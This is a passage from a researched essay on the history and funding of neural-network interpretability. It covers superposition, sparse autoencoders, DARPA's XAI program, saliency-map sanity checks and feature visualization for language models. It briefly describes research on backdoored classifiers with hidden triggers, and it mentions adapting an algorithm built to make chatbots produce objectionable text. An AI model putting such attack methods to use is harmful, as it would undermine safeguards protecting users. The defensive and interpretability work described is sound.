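The pentagon also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. Its two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane. If A's arrow is horizontal, the horizontal neuron gives a positive value for A, B and E, so anyone who studies that neuron alone will find that it responds to three unrelated things.

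This is a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of it applies to real networks. They do point out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Superposition would predict this, because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A researcher who studies a real network sees only h and has to work out the arrows. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rebuild every h from a dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a small language model, the calculation has two steps:

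fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − c) + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first step calculates how strongly each of *m* features is present. In the second, the autoencoder adds up the features' directions d, each of length 1, in those proportions. The c is a fixed offset, and *m* is usually larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts e, d, b and c to make this loss small over a very large number of examples:

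L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activation.

In the pentagon, suppose A is present alone at full strength. A dictionary that contains A's direction can rebuild h with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary without it can combine the two neighbors, B and E, but each needs a strength of 1.62, so the penalty is 3.24λ. Training therefore lowers the loss by moving one of the dictionary's directions toward A. The same happens for the other features because, when each feature is absent 90% of the time, four-fifths of the examples that contain any feature contain only one.

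The researcher has to choose the dictionary size and the value of λ without a known correct answer to check the results against. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. According to the 2026 review, the true features of a trained network are still usually unknown.

### When the ingredients appeared

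None of this mathematics was new in 2023. The main ingredients became available in this order:

- 1996: Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who studied vision, introduced sparse coding. Their program learned to rebuild patches of photographs from a few elements of a large dictionary, and the elements came to look like edges.
- 2011: Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, according to the short history in *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for.
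- 2014: Google trained InceptionV1.
- 2015: Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to words.
- January 2016: Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the different meanings of a word add up to a single vector.
- 2017: Google researchers published the transformer in June. In November, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors.
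- 2019: OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, a transformer language model, so outsiders could study one without training it.

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in text. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. Faruqui and colleagues turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, more than 90% of them zeros, by minimizing a squared error plus an L1 penalty.

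They then tested whether people could make sense of the result. Three judges saw groups of five words, such as *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*. In each group, four words scored highly on one dimension, and the judges had to pick out the fifth, here *identity*. They were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones.

Arora and colleagues came closer to the idea of superposition, and even used the word. Their example is *tie*, which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act:

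v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(match) + α₃v(act)

In their theory, each α is the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia into single artificial words and compared each artificial word's vector with the predicted sum. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for one common type of vector and 0.72 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. They used sparse coding, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, to recover the separate meanings of real words.

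The problem of words with several meanings looks a lot like the problem Olah's group faced with neurons and features. One difference is that a polysemantic word has a vector that is a sum of several meanings, while a polysemantic neuron is one axis that several features share. In both cases, the remedy is to look for a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are used at a time.

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the tool itself, an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units, which they trained on the vectors of 15,000 common words. In one set of original vectors, the strongest dimensions for *remote* grouped words such as *thousands*, *residents*, *palestinian* and *police*. In the new vectors, one strong dimension grouped *villages*, *hamlet* and *huts*, and another grouped *button*, *click*, *password* and *keyboard*, so the autoencoder had separated two senses of the word. In a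 large test, online workers found the new dimensions much easier to interpret.

They also tried the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues later used, but it worked worse than their own, more complicated penalty. To get equally coherent dimensions, they had to set the L1 penalty so high that the reconstructions became poor. A reader in 2017 could have taken this as a reason to avoid the method that later became standard.

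*SPINE* appeared in the same month as *Feature Visualization*, but *SPINE* came from language research and *Feature Visualization* from vision research.

### What the later steps required

The toy network in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) required nothing new. It has ten weights and five constants and is trained on random numbers, so a student could have trained it on a laptop many years earlier. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated some of the main experiments before the article came out, and the two at OpenAI reported doing so with "very little fuss." Elhage and colleagues say that the idea of superposition was not novel. They contributed a clear demonstration of it and a theory of when it occurs.

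Moving from word vectors to the activations inside a network required more data but hardly any new theory. A word has one vector, while a neuron's activation changes with every input, so the autoencoder has to learn from millions or billions of examples. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied sparse coding to transformers more than two years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Olshausen, who had helped introduce sparse coding 25 years earlier, co-wrote it.

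Nobody could have studied a transformer before 2017, and outsiders had few good ones to study before 2019. Work on image networks could have started earlier, because the autoencoder dates from 2011 and InceptionV1 from 2014.

One step did depend on knowledge that nobody had. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that don't have it, find the directions that represent features after training, or combine the two. The first looked cleanest to them, while the second looked like a "massive" sparse coding problem, because the data from a large language model would fill a table with millions of columns and billions of rows.

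Bricken and colleagues spent a significant amount of time on the first approach before they gave it up. They trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a network that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features is present each time, and each feature calls for a different next word. The network is scored on the probability it gives to the correct word:

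- If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network is always right about A and guesses among three words otherwise. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron performs better, so training will produce it. Other attempts also had mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reports that one new kind of neuron increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made others harder to interpret.

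The team also tried more powerful sparse coding methods but set them aside, worried that they could find features the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is less powerful, but it resembles a layer of the network and can handle billions of examples. Using a weaker method on far more data would not be an obvious choice to someone who had not seen the alternatives fail.

### Returning to InceptionV1

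The strongest evidence that sparse autoencoders could have come earlier is that they work on InceptionV1, an old network. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied them to the five early layers that Olah's group had studied most. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training picture, favoring positions with strong activations because most of a typical picture is background. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion activations, with many repeats.

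Gorton then measured how the features in the curve layer responded to computer-drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the same test that Olah's group had used on the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several orientations for which no neuron existed.

The autoencoders also found separate features in neurons that had puzzled the original team. One neuron in an earlier layer, which the team could not classify, contributed to features for brightness gradients, color contrasts and complex striped patterns.

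Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties. The third feature grew weaker and the other two grew stronger, as expected if Gorton was right.

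Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and gives examples without systematically counting how many features make sense. To save computing power, Gorton trained the first autoencoders on only one of the curve layer's several branches. A later experiment on the whole layer showed that many features are spread over several branches, so the first autoencoders must have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports features spread across layers as well. The new curve detectors are still convincing because Gorton could check them against drawings whose shape was known exactly.

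The cost of such an experiment would not have stopped anyone in 2017. The branch Gorton used has 96 neurons, and a dictionary eight times as large has 768 features. The autoencoder then has about 147,000 weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example:

147,000 × 6 × 5 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

This takes about 75 minutes at a trillion operations a second, a modest assumption for a good GPU of that time. Collecting the activations, trying different penalties and repeating failed runs would multiply that time many times over. Gorton had to work around a shortage of computing power, but was the paper's only author and worked at a small company. A university group could have afforded the same experiment.

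A trial in 2017 might well have gone worse than Gorton's, which followed training advice that Anthropic's researchers published in 2024 after training many autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that some features stop activating during training and need resetting, and that more data made the features sharper. A student who tried a small dictionary on a few million activations could have got a disappointing result and dropped the idea.

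### The hindsight objection

Listing the ideas behind a discovery makes it look easier than it was, because the list omits the other approaches that seemed promising at the time. In 2017, someone who wanted to separate the concepts mixed together in a network's neurons had reasonable arguments for rotating the activations, training networks to keep different factors apart, or making the networks larger in the hope that the problem would go away. Even in 2021, Olah presented superposition as one theory of polysemantic neurons, and asked whether anyone could "unfold" a network into a larger one without them. Since he was still asking, a grantmaker could hardly have known the answer in 2017.

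The image work also gave later researchers a way to recognize success. Gorton's features can be identified as missing curve detectors only because Olah's group had described the family, measured its responses and left visible gaps. Otherwise, the significance of a feature that responds to curves at a certain angle would have been unclear. The image work also helped motivate the choice of problem, because researchers would have had little reason to spend years on uninterpretable neurons without evidence that others were interpretable and that the weights between them made sense.

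Few people believed neural networks could be interpreted before they saw it done. In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah recalls a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly, a few years earlier, that all interpretability research was "bullshit."

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was more sympathetic, but he still changed his mind. In November 2021, he wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years before, and he gave Olah much of the credit. He would have guessed that neurons in existing networks were quite polysemantic, but Olah had managed to replace some of them with simple hand-written versions, which suggested to Christiano that he had been mistaken.

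Christiano was most excited by an experiment that removed the curve neurons from InceptionV1 and then replaced them with hand-written versions. Removing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy by 3.3%, and the replacements recovered about half of the loss. He warned that the sample was small and that curve detectors might be among the easiest circuits. But this was the kind of evidence he wanted, and Olah's group had needed years to produce it. If a funder had asked him in 2017 whether to pay for research on superposition, he would probably have been lukewarm.

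The objection is weaker against the work on words. The groups at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon wanted to separate the meanings of words, and they found methods that did so. They did not need to believe for this that anyone could reverse-engineer a network. All three of their papers appeared before the Circuits thread. But the groups lacked a reason to try the same methods on the neurons of an image classifier.

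### Missing ideas and missing attention

The delays have different causes, and the table gives a rough judgment of each. The third column lists the year by which the necessary methods and networks existed.

| Step | Done | Possible by | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining polysemantic neurons by superposition | 2020 | 2016 | Attention |
| Demonstrating superposition in a toy network | 2022 | Before 2016 | Attention |
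| Learning that sparse networks still have polysemantic neurons | 2023 | Unclear | A missing idea |
| Sparse autoencoders on a language model | 2023 | 2017, or 2019 for most outsiders | Some of each |
| Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 | 2024 | 2014 | Attention |

The speed of events after 2022 supports this reading. *Toy Models of Superposition* stated the problem precisely in September 2022. By October 2023, two groups had independently applied sparse autoencoders to language models. One was at Anthropic. The other published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and reported using orders of magnitude less computing power than it takes to train the models. Two groups would probably not have arrived at the same existing technique within 13 months if progress had required a deep new idea.

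There is also a limit to how much attention to a problem can speed up research. Anthropic's team had money, computers and a list of three approaches, and it still needed about a year to find out which one worked. A group that started in 2018 would have needed at least as long, and probably longer, because it would have had no toy network to guide it.

Early success with image models may have drawn attention away from superposition. Olah's group understood most of the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers without an autoencoder, so it always had another readable circuit to study. In his 2023 talk, Olah says that superposition is much more common in transformers, partly because much of what language models know comes up very rarely in text. Researchers who began with language models would have had fewer readable neurons to study.

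Funders can draw attention to a problem fairly cheaply once somebody can state it. *Feature Visualization* stated this problem in November 2017, when it reported that some directions in a layer are meaningful but nobody knew how to find them. Olah believes that superposition is a good topic for researchers without much computing power, and Christiano thought interpretability as a whole was limited by understanding and very unlikely to be limited by computing power. A funder could have offered a year's salary to anyone with a method for finding the directions, and advertised the offer to sparse coding researchers. Subramanian and colleagues had such a method and had already published their code. Open Philanthropy asked for research on polysemantic neurons in 2021, four years after Olah's group had described the problem in print.

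## What happened where large sums were spent?

Two funders have spent large sums on explaining neural networks. The US military agency DARPA began a program in 2017 with a budget of about $73 million over four years, but the money went mainly to explanations for people who use AI systems, and little of it can have reached research like the Circuits thread. Open Philanthropy called for interpretability proposals in 2021, but its money arrived at about the same time as capable language models, new methods and a surge of public interest, so its effect is hard to isolate.

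### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA launched its Explainable AI (XAI) program in May 2017, two months after Distill opened. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended user as someone who relies on an AI system's decisions and needs to know the reasons for them. For example, an intelligence analyst might have to decide whether to follow a system's recommendation to investigate some activity. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), this person would be "a domain expert, but not a machine learning or AI expert." DARPA chose to call the program "explainable" rather than "interpretable" AI because it wanted explanations that such people could use.

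DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) gives the program's budget for 2017, and the 2019 edition gives the later years. The table also shows Assured Autonomy, a program that grew out of XAI and aimed to guarantee that learning systems behave safely.

| Fiscal year | Explainable AI ($ million) | Assured Autonomy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.1 | none |
| 2018 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
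| 2019 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| 2020 (requested) | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Total | 73.4 | 58.8 |

XAI continued into 2021, so it probably cost more than this unless Congress cut the 2020 request. If a team like Olah's cost $3.5 million a year, the middle estimate, the same money would have paid for seven such teams from 2018 to 2020.

DARPA planned to make AI more explainable in three ways:

- Deep explanation meant changing a neural network so that it learned more understandable features, or training a second network to generate explanations for the first.
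- Interpretable models were more structured kinds of model that people could follow from the start.
- Model induction meant treating a network as a black box and working out a simpler model from its inputs and outputs.

None of these requires anyone to work out how a trained network computes its answers. The agency knew such work was possible. Gunning and Aha mention that researchers could already visualize the layers of image networks and match units to concepts, but they present this as a starting point for building networks that explain themselves.

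Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, shared a four-year contract worth close to $8 million with two universities and another company. That is about $2 million a year, between the low and middle estimates for Olah's team.

Charles River's researchers did look inside networks. They started with concepts that a user had defined, examined how the network represented them, and added or removed each concept to see how the output changed. This resembles the experiments in the Circuits thread, in which researchers removed a neuron and looked for new mistakes. But Olah's group started with the neurons and tried to find out what they detected. A user listing concepts in advance would probably not have thought of the pattern that high-low frequency detectors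 respond to.

The program also supported the MIT group behind Network Dissection, which acknowledges this support in its 2017 follow-up paper. Class Central's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the method among the topics of a talk on the program. The original paper came out a month before XAI began, so the program helped extend the method but can't have led to its invention. The acknowledgment doesn't show how much of the research DARPA paid for.

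This is still the closest connection between XAI and the study of circuits, but it was probably small. If the 12 research teams split the $73 million equally, each received roughly $6 million. If one team then spent half its share on studying individual neurons, that would be $3 million, or about 4% of the program's money. Both assumptions are guesses, and other teams may have studied neurons too, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the money would have gone to other things.

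### What XAI's user studies found

To test whether explanations helped people, the evaluators planned to compare users who saw full explanations with users who saw partial explanations or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The measures included how satisfied users were, how well they did the task, and whether they could predict what the system would do next.

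Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, that XAI's studies had about 12,700 participants. Research teams guided 1,900 of them, and the rest worked through the experiments alone, for example on an online labor platform. By comparison, the first test of feature visualizations on neurons inside a network had ten participants. XAI's money evidently bought a routine of testing explanations on people, which interpretability lacked.

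The main findings were modest. People preferred systems that gave reasons. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the system was wrong. Reading an explanation also took mental effort, which could make people perform worse.

Some individual projects did well. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on explaining a program that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. They showed radiologists similar images from the program's training data, and the radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at judging the condition itself. Researchers at Berkeley made a classifier check its evidence against the evidence it had used in training, and its accuracy on pictures of birds rose from 82.3% to 85.0%.

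A Carnegie Mellon University project on poisoned classifiers came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. A poisoned classifier has been trained to make a mistake whenever an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small colored patch. The researchers built a tool that altered images to estimate possible triggers and let a person test them. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the available automatic systems. This didn't require reverse-engineering the network, so some of the benefits people hope for from mechanistic interpretability may be available more cheaply.

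These are the agency's own highlights, so they probably show the program at its best. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the Charles River project, were more cautious, concluding that explanations have to be highly tailored to each situation and that some systems that seem to perform well are too brittle to explain.

The curve circuit would have been a poor explanation by XAI's standards, because it describes about 50,000 weights and would not help an analyst decide whether to trust a label. The program's results are therefore little evidence of whether $73 million could have sped up reverse-engineering. They do show that a large budget for "explaining AI" could go almost entirely to work other than reverse-engineering without anyone misusing it.

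### A test that popular explanations failed

Someone who gave money to this field in 2017 without choosing a particular kind of research would probably have paid for more saliency maps. A saliency map shades the pixels of an image according to how much they seem to matter to a network's decision. The simplest version is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the network's score for a class, such as "bird," so the map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Researchers had proposed many refinements to make the maps less noisy, and had often judged them by whether they looked sensible.

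*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested in two ways whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether a saliency map depends on the weights a network has learned. It replaced the weights in a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then did the same to each earlier layer in turn until nothing the network had learned was left, making a new map at each step. A map that explains the network's decision should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

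To test the role of the training data, they shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labeled "seven." They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures it did no better than guessing, so it had no real skill for a map to explain. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Result |
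|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input, and integrated gradients | Positive and negative values changed, but the maps still outlined the object |
| Guided backpropagation, and its combination with GradCAM | Failed, with maps that hardly changed when the weights were random |

Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about any network. People often expect a network to use an object's outline, so these maps look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

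A small example shows why the methods in the third row can also mislead. Suppose an image has one black background pixel with value 0 and two white pixels, belonging to a digit, with value 1. The network is a simple weighted sum, so its gradient is just its weights. Multiplying by the input gives these maps:

| | Background pixel | First digit pixel | Second digit pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
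| Map from trained weights | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Random weights | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The background is zero in both maps, whatever the weights are, so if the display shows only the size of each value, not its sign, both show the digit against an empty background. A person would see two reasonable explanations, although one of the networks has learned nothing.

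*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review of explanation methods, notes that only two of the methods fully passed the tests. It also notes that for some of the others, a numerical comparison distinguished trained networks from random ones when the pictures looked very similar. Adebayo and colleagues admit that they rescaled the maps, which can hide useful properties of some methods. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

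Still, the failures were serious. Adebayo and colleagues say some of the failing methods were widely deployed, and cite researchers who had already used one of them, guided backpropagation, in a system for ultrasound images. Extra money for saliency maps in 2017 could have gone to refining methods that first needed a basic check.

Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as easy to implement, and shuffling the labels of a small collection of handwritten digits costs almost nothing. Earlier researchers had already warned that some of these methods barely distinguished one neuron from another. As with the tests of feature visualization, the delay seems to have come from what researchers thought was worth checking, which a larger budget alone would not have changed.

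Olah's group read its account of the curve detectors from the weights, and random weights don't form arcs, so the account would almost certainly pass both tests. A funder who understood this difference in 2017 could have used it to choose between proposals, while other funders would have seen two kinds of attractive picture and noticed that many more people were making saliency maps.

### How DARPA used its extra money

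DARPA's budget for its explainable AI program, XAI, rose by more than a third between 2019 and the 2020 request. DARPA attributes the increase to continued work on explainable methods, faster integration into working systems, and more testing. The agency also planned to spend $58.8 million on Assured Autonomy from 2018 to 2020, mostly to develop formal verification, simulation-based testing and related methods for checking that a system stays within safe limits.

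DARPA's choices were reasonable for an agency that wanted soldiers and analysts to be able to use AI, but a foundation worried about AI risk might have chosen differently. Open Philanthropy knew Olah's work and could have asked him what to fund. DARPA's experience is evidence about the effect of funding the field as it was, but we can't infer from it what a grant reserved for reverse-engineering would have achieved.

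### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

Open Philanthropy made grants of that kind possible in October 2021, when it asked for proposals on AI alignment and Olah wrote the section on interpretability. His conditions would have excluded most of the work XAI funded. Projects had to connect a network's weights to algorithms that people can understand, work on standard networks, and be able to discover algorithms nobody had expected. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole.

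The call also gave newcomers a place to start. Olah recommended looking for new features and circuits because researchers could reliably find some and get interesting results. He pointed to free notebooks that reproduced earlier findings. He also suggested that larger networks might be manageable, since families of similar neurons, such as the curve detectors, can make some early circuits up to 50 times simpler to understand.

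A funder could not have written quite the same call for proposals in 2017, because its examples, its notebooks and much of its argument that reverse-engineering is possible came from the Circuits thread, which did not exist yet. The funder could have asked for the same kind of research, but would have had much less to show applicants or to judge them by.

The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first listed a total of $14,459,002, and a version of the page updated in March 2024 lists $15,700,072. Both totals cover several subjects, including ways of measuring risk and of making language models truthful, and neither version lists the amount for each recipient.

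The later version names five recipients for interpretability:

- David Bau at Northeastern University
- Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University
- Ruth Fong at Princeton
- Surya Ganguli at Stanford
- Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto

The 2022 version left out Ganguli but listed the other four, along with two people without an institution, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. If all the named recipients had received equal amounts, interpretability would have received about $3.4 million on the later list and $3.6 million on the earlier one. Either amount is roughly a year's cost for a team like Olah's at the middle estimate, and about a twentieth of XAI's budget.

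Bau had led the work on Network Dissection at MIT, so a funder interested in AI safety was now supporting a researcher whose group DARPA had supported five years earlier. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models. A funder might have approached him in 2017, but his case makes the effect of the grants harder to judge because he had been doing related research for years without them.

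The grants could have helped the field expand, but they probably came too late to cause its first big advances with language models. Anthropic, which was among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, paid for its own research. A professor who received a grant in April 2022 might have recruited a doctoral student that autumn and published the student's first results in 2024.

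The number of people working on interpretability also grew. About ten people were working on projects in the online channel for circuits research in mid-2020, and the training program MATS has since expanded greatly. But MATS covers other safety research too, and many of its applicants must have become interested in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Newcomers also had better subjects to study, since they could download small transformers and read Anthropic's explanations of how to analyze them.

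A comparison with the years before 2020 would therefore overstate the effect of money, because the changes had several causes. Larger offers came later still, with $40 million from Open Philanthropy for technical AI safety research in 2025 and a call from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, in 2026. Researchers who answer these calls start with tools and trained colleagues that nobody had in 2017, so even excellent results would not show that the same money could have produced them then.

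### When money arrived before experienced staff

Some organizations received large sums while they still had too few experienced people. *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers organizations that had received more than $10 million a year. One was Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit whose work included interpretability. In October 2022, it was recruiting for a program of interpretability experiments.

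*Linkpost Critiques of Redwood Research* summarizes anonymous complaints that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, too little contact with others in the field, problems with its work culture, and disappointing research. Anonymous criticism deserves some caution, but one of Redwood's leaders agreed that Redwood was producing too little. This leader blamed how it was set up and its weak management, a common problem in young organizations. Open Philanthropy staff had raised the idea of expanding, which later looked like a mistake from inside Redwood.

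The critics thought some of the money should have gone to university laboratories instead. An interpretability researcher who supervised MATS fellows replied to them in the discussion. This was after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety. The researcher liked most of the critics' proposals and was already trying to get more money for one professor's laboratory, but did not think a lack of money was the obstacle.

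It was difficult to judge professors and how much more money their laboratories could use. Interpretability needs little computing power, and universities can't easily hire a group of engineers, so the researcher thought it was hard to spend more than about $1 million productively at a university. Some academics also didn't know how to apply for funding, or were uncomfortable taking money from donors associated with effective altruism.

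The critics had suggested one-year grants of around $100,000 each for 20 people early in their careers, which would have cost only $2 million. The researcher liked the idea but said somebody would have to run the program and that the recipients might not do good work without a mentor.

This is the opinion of one researcher, who admitted to being biased against academia. The critics named several academic groups that could use more money for AI safety, but acknowledged that there were fewer good opportunities in interpretability alone. The researcher also thought that Olah and his collaborators had quite possibly done more than half of the valuable interpretability work for AI safety, even though many more people were working on it by then.

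## How well did the results carry over to transformers?

By the time funders offered larger grants for interpretability, much of the research had moved from image networks to transformers, and the best-known techniques carried over badly. Researchers could not easily construct inputs that show what a language model's neurons respond to, and those neurons were harder to understand than the ones in image networks. The aim of explaining a network from its weights did carry over, as did strict habits of testing. Both reached the first circuits work on transformers mainly through one person, Chris Olah.

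### Optimizing words instead of pixels

Feature visualization improves an image in thousands of tiny steps, such as brightening a pixel by 1%. Text can't be changed this gradually, for example by moving a sentence 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog," because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers smoothly. But the list that activates a neuron most strongly usually doesn't belong to any token, and rounding to the nearest token can give a poor answer. Suppose each embedding were a single number, three words had embeddings of 0, 2 and 5, and a neuron's activation peaked at 10 for the value 3. The nearest word, at 2, might produce an activation of only 1, while the word at 0 produces 6. Trying every prompt isn't feasible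 either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

In 2018, researchers tried optimizing smooth approximations of text. This failed on BERT, a transformer that Google released that year, and had moderate success on smaller models, according to Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They got further by adapting an algorithm that others had developed to make chatbots produce objectionable text:

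1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each position in a prompt, use the gradient to estimate which 512 replacement tokens would improve the score most.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced, and run them through the model to get their true scores.
4. Keep the best prompts and go back to step 2, for 300 rounds.

The score of a prompt *t* is

f(t) − λH(t)

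Here f(t) is the neuron's activation and H(t) measures how improbable the model finds the text. The penalty favors natural sentences, much as the penalties in image work favor pictures without noise. The method compares eight prompts under eight different values of λ, because the best balance between the two terms varies from neuron to neuron.

Thompson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." It also fired strongly for the misspelling "exmaple" and for odd combinations such as "ie for example," which a researcher would be unlikely to find by searching ordinary text. But across 60 runs from different random prompts, the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and below about 5 the neuron responded to many other things. For another neuron, the best reasonably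 natural prompt was "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a," which has no apparent meaning.

People are still trying to improve the method. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for it, inspired by the work on vision models. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, started the search from text to which the model assigns high probability, and kept several groups of prompts apart so that they wouldn't converge on one mediocre answer. On features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they report stronger activations than three earlier methods achieved. A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU, so 10,000 features would take about nine days. That is not much more than the six days estimated for a picture of every neuron in InceptionV1, so computing costs did not hold feature visualization back in language models.

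More than eight years after *Feature Visualization*, Cardoso and colleagues still describe its approach as underexplored for language models. Most researchers instead search a large body of text for the passages that make a neuron or feature fire most. They may not have lost much, since ordinary photographs worked better than optimized images when Borowski and colleagues tested people on InceptionV1. Language also lets a researcher edit a sentence and immediately see the neuron's activation change, an advantage Olah says he is grateful for.

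### Neurons in CLIP and BERT

In spring 2021, two papers gave opposite impressions of how well the study of single neurons would work beyond ordinary image classifiers.

The encouraging result came from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match images with captions. It combines an image network with a transformer that reads text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons that respond to the same concept in several forms. OpenAI's post of the same name describes one that fires for pictures of a spider, the written word "spider," and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in the human brain, including one that responds to the actress Halle Berry.

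The researchers reused nearly everything from the earlier project. Shan Carter made activation atlases of CLIP, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 1,500 images to see what some neurons responded to, and Gabriel Goh developed new versions of feature visualization. The seven people with the most credits on the earlier Distill articles wrote this article with Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP. Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read and suggested a way to exploit this. Chelsea Voss confirmed that CLIP could misidentify an object if it had a label with another object's name on it.

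CLIP connected the study of images to the study of language, but it did not show that the methods worked on transformers. The neurons were in its convolutional image network, which received words as pixels. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) came closer. It examined a transformer trained only on text, which researchers then connected to a vision system without changing the transformer's weights. Some of the transformer's neurons activated on particular things in images and pushed the model toward related words.

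The discouraging paper was *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. They picked BERT neurons at random and looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated each neuron most.

For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, while those from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, people took objects out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked only at the Quora sentences would have confidently mislabeled the neuron.

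Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything strongly. For comparison, some sets came from random directions in activation space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

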